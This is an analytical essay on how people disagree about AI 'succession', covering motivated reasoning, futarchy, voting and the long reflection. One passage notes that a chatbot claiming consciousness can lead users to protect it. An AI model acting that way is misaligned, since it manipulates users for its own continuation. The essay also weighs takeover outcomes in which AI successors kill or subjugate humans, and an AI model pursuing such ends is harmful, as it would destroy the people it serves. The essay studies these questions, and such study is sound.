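In 2009, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested how Americans reacted to nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Some participants read a balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, and others read nothing about either. The account increased disagreement between people with different cultural outlooks. Without it, they gave similar answers about whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. Among those who read it, people who favoured individual freedom and traditional authority were much more positive than people who favoured equality and collective action.

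Kahan and other colleagues later gave people a table of numbers and asked what it showed. Some participants saw results from a trial of a skin cream, and others saw crime figures from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The table was easy to misread. People who were good with numbers usually did better on the skin cream version, whatever their politics. On the gun ban version, their skill helped much more when the correct answer suited their side. This suggested that clever people are especially good at defending what they already think. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

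People with different outlooks usually have different prior beliefs as well as different values, and Kahan's two experiments don't fully separate the two. For example, someone who has seen good evidence that gun bans work has a legitimate reason to check a table more carefully when it suggests otherwise. The experiments therefore don't prove that wishes shape beliefs.

The psychologists Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues (2000) concluded that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general good or bad feeling about it. They called this the affect heuristic. People who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it isn't very risky, though a very beneficial technology can also be very risky. This link grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, participants read that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits,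 and many then judged its risks to be lower, although the text contained no information about risk. Other texts described the risks and changed people's opinion of the benefits.

The same thing could easily happen with succession. A person who loves the idea of minds that compose music for a billion years might come to believe that the handover will be peaceful, although the music is no evidence for this. Someone who finds the idea repulsive might become more confident that the successors will feel nothing. They would sincerely report different outcome and steering beliefs, and a study would count their disagreement as factual.

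A pattern in Field's survey fits this explanation. People who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI 3.4 out of 5 on average, while people who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. Wanting AGI may lead people to believe that AI can always be turned off, but it would also be reasonable to want AGI because of that belief. Respondents answered both questions only once, so the survey can't show which view came first.

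People don't simply believe what they would like to be true. The concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project presumably wanted humanity to survive, but they gave it much worse odds than the sceptics did. Several of them became more hopeful when governments started to pay attention, as people do when they follow evidence. If wishes distort beliefs about AI, they must do so less directly.

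### Kulveit's explanation and its critics

Kulveit describes one indirect way that people's values can affect their beliefs about AI. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Expecting machines to make one's work and achievements obsolete is sad, and thinking about extinction is frightening. People also like to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from the past few centuries that technology generally improves life. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve the resulting tension to spread whether or not they are true.

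Successionism relieves much of this tension at once. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, its builders are heroes and there is less reason to mourn. Kulveit thinks the idea draws on already popular ones, such as contempt for human cruelty, the expansion of moral concern to new groups, and the belief that history has a direction. It also uses the image of AIs as our children, which the roboticist Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton have both used. AI systems may spread such ideas too, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can lead its users to protect it. Kulveit acknowledges that people more often relieve the tension in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AGI first.

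One critic replied that someone could write almost the same essay about AI safety. He thought it was bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and he feared that both camps would use such explanations against each other. Another critic mentioned Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have secret and important knowledge.

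It is easy to suggest how each view about AI risk might suit the people who hold it. A reader who liked the essay wondered whether believing in near-certain doom was comfortable for him, because further bad news would hardly hurt and nobody could blame him for failing. In the discussion of the forecasting project, someone observed that the concerned experts are among the most important people in history if they are right, while the superforecasters would have lost little by changing their minds. Scepticism about AI risk is also comfortable, because it lets people carry on as usual.

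Kulveit conceded that he had similar worries about the ideas surrounding doom, and that examples from several sides would have improved the essay. But he defended his choice of successionism as a case that needs explaining, saying that almost no philosophers endorse the versions he discussed and that people with philosophical training quickly see mistakes in them. This may be a fair criticism of a manifesto that derives ethics from thermodynamics, but it is less fair to the impersonal view of value, which has had serious defenders since at least Sidgwick, even if few of them have called for humanity's replacement.

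Someone else objected that Kulveit was assuming other people feel as he does. Some supporters of succession may feel no fear or sadness about it, in which case the belief has no tension to relieve. A person can also hold a belief because it is comforting and still be right. Kulveit says at the outset that he won't examine whether successionism is true, so his account of why it spreads can't count against it.

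In an appendix to his essay, Kulveit makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. He thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to come about by default are good. Someone could accept the modest claim because of their values alone, but the claim about what happens by default also requires outcome and steering beliefs. Evidence can count against those beliefs regardless of why people find them attractive.

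He expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to the development of AGI. If his psychological account is right, successionism should be more common inside AI companies than among similar engineers elsewhere. That finding alone wouldn't confirm his explanation, because people who already like the idea of artificial successors may be more likely to apply for jobs at those companies. Researchers would have to survey the same people about their views before they joined and again a few years later.

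## What would turn the dispute into a choice between worlds

A survey of AI company staff could show how opinions about succession spread, but not whether supporters and opponents would still disagree if they faced the same options. Testing this would require both sides to accept the same descriptions of the possible worlds as complete enough to judge. They would also have to agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each world, because people can choose only policies, not worlds. And each person would have to rank the worlds precisely enough to say what risks they would take to reach one.

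### Describing the worlds

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for their "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe. One blogger has sometimes privately put his at 12%, but he declines to give a figure in public because he thinks "doom" covers at least seven different outcomes. The table lists these outcomes, along with four features that any description of such a world has to specify.

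| Outcome | Who lives | Who is conscious | Who decides | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outdo people at everything, including friendship | Humans and AIs | Humans, perhaps AIs | Unclear | Perhaps |
| People never get the long, rich lives they hoped AI would bring | Humans and AIs | Humans, perhaps AIs | Unclear | Perhaps |
| War and low birth rates shrink humanity while machines take over its work | Ever fewer humans, and AIs | Humans, perhaps AIs | States that depend on machines | Partly |
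| AI successors kill everyone and settle the galaxies | AIs | Probably the AIs | AIs | No |
| A paperclip maximiser kills everyone | An AI | Probably nobody | The AI | No |
| A newly discovered technology destroys civilisation or the biosphere | Few humans or none | Any survivors | Any survivors | Probably not |
| An AI keeps people alive and tortures them | Humans and an AI | Humans, perhaps the AI | The AI | Not the victims |

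People would rank these outcomes very differently. Mundane Mandy, who wants her friends and family to flourish, would much rather see humanity shrink than have successors kill everyone. Galaxy-brain Gavin might prefer the successors, if he thought they would keep flourishing. The blogger compares a shrinking humanity to American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26.5 million to 6.7 million after cars and tractors replaced them. The same proportional fall would return the human population of the United States to its 1906 level, and people would disagree about whether that counts as doom or just a smaller country.

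He thinks it would be an atrocity if successors killed everyone. But if they had learned from human culture and had roughly human motives, he thinks their civilisation might still be worth 70% of what humans could have achieved, whereas a universe of paperclips would be worth nothing. On that scale, a 20% chance of such successors reduces the future's expected value by 6%, compared with 20% for the same chance of paperclips. Two people who both gave a p(doom) of 20% could therefore be worried about losses of very different sizes.

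Soares's seven grades sort worlds by how good they are, which is part of what people disagree about, so they don't solve this problem. A neutral description would specify who lives and how the others died, who has experiences, who makes the important decisions, and whether anyone could later reverse those decisions. Reversibility matters to both sides because it determines whether people could correct a mistaken ranking.

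A description of a world is complete enough when neither side can name another fact that would change how it ranks the worlds. But people often find out what they care about only when someone shows them a world without it, as with the insects missing from the plastic forest. Researchers have the same difficulty. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the eight-week project on AI risk, acknowledge that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad.

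### Odds under each policy

Even a precise p(doom) isn't enough to decide what to do, because it leaves out which policy it assumes. The blogger imagines being asked in 1900 for the probability of disaster from the greenhouse effect and answering 20%. His questioner then demands a ban on heavy industry until someone can remove carbon dioxide from the air. But a 20% chance of disaster doesn't show that a ban would be better than the alternatives.

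People who want to compare policies need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a policy is adopted. In the Cato Institute's *Decision markets meta policy*, Hanson gives the example of a bill to subsidise research, with one forecast of the size of the economy in twenty years if the bill passes and another if it fails. To compare policies on succession, people would have to estimate the chance of successors with rich lives if governments banned superintelligence for twenty years, and the chance if they didn't.

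People can agree about the technology and still disagree about these odds. The sceptics in the eight-week project gave a median chance of 90% that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe still ended up more than a hundredfold apart.

People can also agree about every feature of the successors and still combine the odds differently. The blogger estimates the chance that successors would be conscious (80%), consist of more than one mind (90%), care about each other if they wanted to have fun (99%), get bored (90%), avoid merely manipulating their own reward signals (80%) and keep learning (90%). Multiplying these gives 46%, which he lowers to a third because the list is incomplete. He then multiplies the chances that each feature will be missing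 to get the chance that all six will be, about four in ten million, and treats this as his estimate for a universe with nothing of value. But if a world without consciousness is worthless, his figures imply at least a 20% chance of a worthless world. Someone who thinks unconscious minds could still make something valuable would need a different calculation, so the odds of a worthless world depend on values as well as forecasts.

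### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Hanson has proposed a form of government that would separate the two. In futarchy, as he calls it, people vote on what they want, and betting markets estimate how to get it. Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, describes how it would work. Applied to a ban on superintelligence, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, $W$, which runs from 0 to 1 and which officials will calculate afterwards.
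2. Someone proposes a policy $N$, in this case a twenty-year ban. The alternative is the status quo, $Q$.
3. Traders bet on $W$ in two markets. Bets in one market count only if the ban becomes law, and bets in the other count only if it doesn't. A trader who pays 62 cents in the first market gets her money back if the ban fails.
4. If the price in the first market stays clearly above the price in the second, the ban becomes law.
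5. When officials have calculated $W$, each contract that still counts pays that fraction of a dollar. If $W$ turns out to be 0.70, the trader makes 8 cents.

The prices give conditional estimates of welfare. Suppose a contract that pays $W$ only if the ban passes costs 31 cents, and one that pays a dollar only if the ban passes costs 50 cents. The second price implies a 50% chance that the ban will pass. Dividing the first price by the second gives 0.62, the market's estimate of welfare under a ban, written $E[W \mid N]$. The government adopts the ban if this estimate is clearly higher than $E[W \mid Q]$.

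The system doesn't favour either side in advance. In *Futarchy*, Hanson says it could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators think would achieve it. It could also produce succession or a permanent ban. Ann and Ben would argue in public about how much a world of successors is worth, and traders would supply the probabilities.

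Defining $W$ would therefore involve much of the dispute. Hanson suggests that a nation might give a 10% weight to people anywhere in the world, and 50% to groups such as allies and possible children. Representatives would have to decide whether to give digital minds one of these weights or none. He also suggests discounting welfare by a few per cent a year. At 3%, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now for about a seven-trillionth. Such a discount might be reasonable for choosing a tax, but it would give negligible weight to almost all of the future that supporters of succession care about.

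Representatives could also put a policy into the measure itself. In Hanson's example, welfare gets a large bonus if the government builds a road, so traders have to agree that building it raises welfare. He thinks courts might forbid such tricks, or the public might treat them as scandalous. But an opponent of succession might want $W$ to be zero whenever humans aren't in charge. If they care about human control for its own sake, this is an honest statement of their values, and no court could easily tell it from a trick. Tyler Cowen has made the more general objection that values and beliefs can't be separated so easily.

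Officials would then have to measure the result. They can estimate a nation's income from accounts, but they have no comparable way to establish whether its digital citizens are conscious. Until they find one, traders who bet that those citizens would be conscious can't collect their winnings.

Even an accurate market might lead us to choose the wrong policy. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional price estimates what to expect if you *observe* a policy, not what the policy would cause. For example, traders might expect governments to ban superintelligence if and only if there is a terrible AI accident. Suppose that after an accident welfare would be 0.5 with a ban and 0.3 without one, and that without an accident it would be 0.75 with a ban and 0.7 without one. The ban helps in both cases. But traders would infer an accident from a ban and no accident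 from the lack of one, so they would price welfare at 0.5 with the ban and 0.7 without it, which makes the ban look harmful.

Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that conditioning on random decisions solves the problem. If a lottery occasionally chose the policy, traders could bet on what would happen in those cases, and a ban would no longer be a sign that an accident had happened. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that no payout rule can both reward knowledge of a policy's effects and let people act on it. That seems too pessimistic about decisions that come up often, such as where to build stadiums, because a lottery could settle a few and the resulting prices could guide the rest. But few people would accept even a small chance of a lottery deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

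### Bets on the far future

The consequences of succession may take centuries to appear, and traders won't wait that long to be paid. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who sees a contract at 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60, so she expects to make 10 cents. That is an excellent return if the contract pays out tomorrow, but over five years she could make nearly 11 cents, with much less risk, by putting the 50 cents in a bond at 4% interest.

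The delay can also push prices towards 50%. When a contract costs 20 cents, someone who thinks the event will happen has to tie up 20 cents, while someone who thinks it won't has to tie up 80. Waiting discourages the second person more, so the price drifts up. At high prices the effect reverses. If this happened in both of a futarchy's markets, the difference between the two policies' prices could shrink until neither policy seemed clearly better.

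The betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open bets, partly to address this problem. To test how much this helps, Maresca simulated markets in which language models did the trading. Extending the time until payment from four days to two years moved prices by only 0.72 percentage points, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen (2013) found in real markets. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but two years isn't very long. Maresca also gave the traders the same information in both versions, so the result concerns the cost of waiting for payment, not the difficulty of predicting what will happen.

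Hanson has answered doubts about long horizons since he first proposed futarchy. In a mailing-list message, Hanson (2000) pointed out that stock markets implicitly forecast the indefinite future, since a share price is a weighted average of all the profits a company is ever expected to make. Shareholders don't have to wait for those profits, because they can sell their shares. Traders in a futarchy could also sell early, but the price means something only if someone will eventually calculate $W$ and pay. It is hard to be confident of that when the bet is on whether human institutions will survive.

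In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson replied to Paul Hewitt, who thought forecasts of national welfare over twenty years would be mostly guesswork. Hanson accepted that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, but said their accuracy never falls to zero, and that markets need only do better than existing institutions. That is a good reason to try markets, but it doesn't give the two sides odds they both accept, because someone can think a market is the best forecaster available and still consider its estimate of the next thousand years nearly worthless.

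If people bet on whether humanity will survive, the winners may not be alive to collect. Hanson proposed a way round this in *Refuge Markets*. People would trade tickets to a shelter, which are available now and would keep their value until just before a disaster. A rise in their price would be a sign of danger. This might work for a pandemic, but a shelter offers less protection from a hostile superintelligence, so the tickets could stay cheap even if a takeover was likely. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* adds that people who bet on a catastrophe make money only if it happens, so someone whose warning led the government to prevent it would lose the bet.

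*Mantic Monday*, an Astral Codex Ten post, suggests giving up on payment and asking the people with the best record on near-term questions what they predict about the distant future. That would be cheap and probably better than nothing. But Rosenberg and colleagues ask, without answering, how much we should trust the predictions about 2100 made by whichever group turns out to be right about 2030. People who predict next year's AI models well might not be much better than others at predicting how superintelligent successors would behave.

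### The probability at which someone would switch

The two sides can compare their values without first agreeing on the odds. We can ask each person what odds would change their mind.

Suppose that building a superintelligence has probability $q$ of leading to W, the successors with rich lives, and otherwise leads to E, the successors with nothing of value. Holding back is worth 0.6, as before. Ann values W at 0.9, so she builds if $0.9q > 0.6$, that is, if $q$ is above two-thirds. Ben values W at 0.4, so building would be worth only 0.4 to him even if W were certain, and he holds back whatever $q$ is.

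Ann thinks any successors would have about an 86% chance of rich lives. If neuroscientists convinced her that the chance was 50%, she would want to hold back. No evidence about the successors could persuade Ben to build in this gamble, so his only remaining question is how much W is worth. If Ann's estimate fell below two-thirds, she and Ben would make the same decision despite their different values.

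However, the 0.6 is a forecast too, and it should be lower if a nuclear war is likely or if someone else would build a superintelligence anyway. Here is how the switching probabilities change with it:

| Value of holding back | Ann builds if $q$ is above | Ben builds if $q$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | Never |
| 0.5 | 56% | Never |
| 0.4 | 44% | Never (indifferent at 100%) |
| 0.3 | 33% | 75% |
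| 0.2 | 22% | 50% |

So Ben's "never" reflects his expectations as well as his values. If he came to think that humanity would probably destroy itself without AI, he might see succession as a rescue. Anyone who says they would never accept succession should also say what they expect to happen without it.

The blogger's argument shows why it helps to write the numbers down. He compares two buttons. One means pursuing AI, with a 10% chance that AI successors will kill everyone and build a civilisation worth 70% of ours. The other means a thirty-year pause, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills perhaps 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. He says he would pursue AI, but would choose the pause if the danger were an AI that would only make paperclips.

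If everything else goes well and scores 1, pursuing AI is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. The pause is worth 0.85, plus 0.15 times the value of the world after the war. If the successors make only paperclips and are worth 0, pursuing AI is still worth 0.90. Even then, he would prefer the pause only if he valued the post-war world, a permanently pre-industrial humanity, at more than a third of the best future. That is hard to reconcile with his estimate that it would contain less than a billionth of a billionth as many years of life. Given his probabilities, pursuing AI is therefore the better choice even if the successors are worthless, so his view of their value hardly affects the decision.

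The value of the successors' civilisation matters more if AI is riskier. If the chance of takeover is 20%, the chance of nuclear war is unchanged, and the world after a war is worth nothing, pursuing AI beats the pause only if the successors' civilisation is worth more than a quarter of the best human future. This still ignores any risk from AI after the pause ends, and counting that risk would favour pursuing AI now. People who disagreed about succession could each work out which of these numbers would have to change for them to press the other button.

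### When only values differ

Ann and Ben might eventually agree on the descriptions and the odds but still want different things. Voting is the obvious way to decide, but it may not produce a clear winner even when everyone is fully informed.

Suppose three equal groups choose between holding back, full replacement by successors, and AI rule with humans as comfortable dependants. The first group wants humans to govern themselves, and would rather humanity ended than lived as dependants. It ranks holding back first, replacement second and dependence last. The second group wants as many flourishing minds as possible, and ranks replacement first, dependence second and holding back last. The third mostly wants people to live well, so it ranks dependence first, holding back second and replacement last. Two of the three groups prefer holding back to replacement, two prefer replacement to dependence,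 and two prefer dependence to holding back, so whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another.

Hanson notes that such cycles are common in theory but don't seem to be a large problem in practice, perhaps because voters are ignorant. Better information might make the cycles worse. He therefore suggests stable institutions, such as large legislatures whose members have staggered terms. These institutions might prevent a country from reversing its policy every year, but one temporary majority for replacement would be enough to make the decision permanent.

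Future minds have no vote either. If we gave votes to all the minds that might exist, the outcome would depend on which possible minds we counted. We could limit votes to minds that already existed, but then whoever could create the most minds would win. Excluding future minds is simpler, but it leaves the decision to the group that would lose power.

Bargaining takes account of how strongly people care. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls an exchange between people with different moral views "moral trade". Supporters might accept a delay of several decades in return for serious research into consciousness, and opponents might agree to let successors settle other galaxies one day if humans were guaranteed to keep the Earth. Both sides could prefer this bargain to years of conflict.

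But each side's bargaining power depends on what happens if the talks fail. A company that is already building a superintelligence has little reason to offer much. People also gain by exaggerating, so Ben may say that he would never switch even if he would. And successors might not keep a promise once they were much stronger than the humans it protected. Whether they would keep it is a question about alignment, so the two sides would again be disagreeing about facts.

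Dividing the universe would let several kinds of world exist. The two sides might not want the same parts of it. Many opponents care most about the Earth, while a supporter who wants a trillion flourishing minds could use energy and raw materials from almost anywhere. If each side has an even chance of winning a contest for everything, and counts losing as worth nothing, each can expect half of what it wants. If humans instead took 1% of the resources and could live as they liked on that, the opponents would get nearly everything they wanted, and the supporters would get the other 99% of the resources.

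A division would disappoint anyone who wants humans to direct the whole future. It would also leave open what each region may do inside its borders. If one region's rulers created billions of suffering minds, few people elsewhere would accept that this was none of their business. Someone would have to enforce any agreement to forbid such things across interstellar distances. If the successors' region grew faster, humans might also have to rely on the successors' goodwill.

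### Keeping the choice open

Another possibility is to postpone the decision until people have thought about it much more. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long period, perhaps centuries, considering what kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring it about. He and the philosopher William MacAskill call the second stage the long reflection.

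Even Ann has a reason to wait if she could learn whether the successors would have rich lives. If $q$ is 80%, building now is worth 0.72 to her. If she knew the answer first, she would build in the 80% of cases where it was yes and hold back in the others, which is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. She should therefore accept any delay that provides the answer and lowers this value by less than 0.12. If nobody can ever find out, she gains nothing by waiting. Ben would hold back whatever the answer, so the two could support the same policy for a while.

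Delay favours some values over others, though. Centuries of reflection would be a disaster for people now alive who hope that a superintelligence will cure ageing. On the impersonal view, the loss would be very small, because the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in several billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year.

Waiting can also be dangerous. The blogger's 15% chance of civilisation-ending war in thirty years is about 0.5% a year, and at that rate humanity would have about a one-in-three chance of avoiding such a war for two centuries. Ord puts safety before reflection for this reason. But reaching safety might require advanced AI, which would bring the disputed decision forward.

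Hanson objects to the long reflection because ordinary choices add up to changes that are hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take something close to a world government, with far more intrusive powers than preventing nuclear war would require. MacAskill recognises part of this problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to stop anyone from locking in the world's values too early.

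The result may also depend on who reflects. If only humans take part, a process meant to leave the matter open might favour human rule. Including AIs would help, but the developers who trained them could influence what they said. Even then, the participants might never agree.

### What the comparison leaves out

Any list of worlds will be incomplete. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that building leads to something nobody has thought of, and treats the other 90% as the earlier gamble between W and E. If the unlisted outcome is as bad as E, she needs $q$ to be above 74% before she builds. If it is as good as the best human future, 62% is enough. She can estimate the chance of a surprise from how often people have been surprised before, but she can't say how good the outcome will be, and its value might even lie outside the range between E and F.

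Some people also can't rank worlds that they fully understand. A person may have no preference between a guaranteed W and a good human future. If they like both equally, adding one more happy galaxy to W should make them prefer W. If it doesn't, their preferences are incomplete. They might refuse the gamble when $q$ is below 60%, accept it when $q$ is above 90%, and have no preference in between. Learning more facts about the successors needn't close that gap, and making them name a number could produce a preference they didn't have.

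Other people care how a world comes about as well as what it contains, and adding its history to the description may not satisfy them. Someone may think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives at any odds, in which case asking for their switching probability doesn't address their objection. They may also object to a choice because a market or an unelected committee made it, even if they would have voted for it themselves. For people like that, the two sides would have to agree on who may decide, and how, before comparing the worlds.
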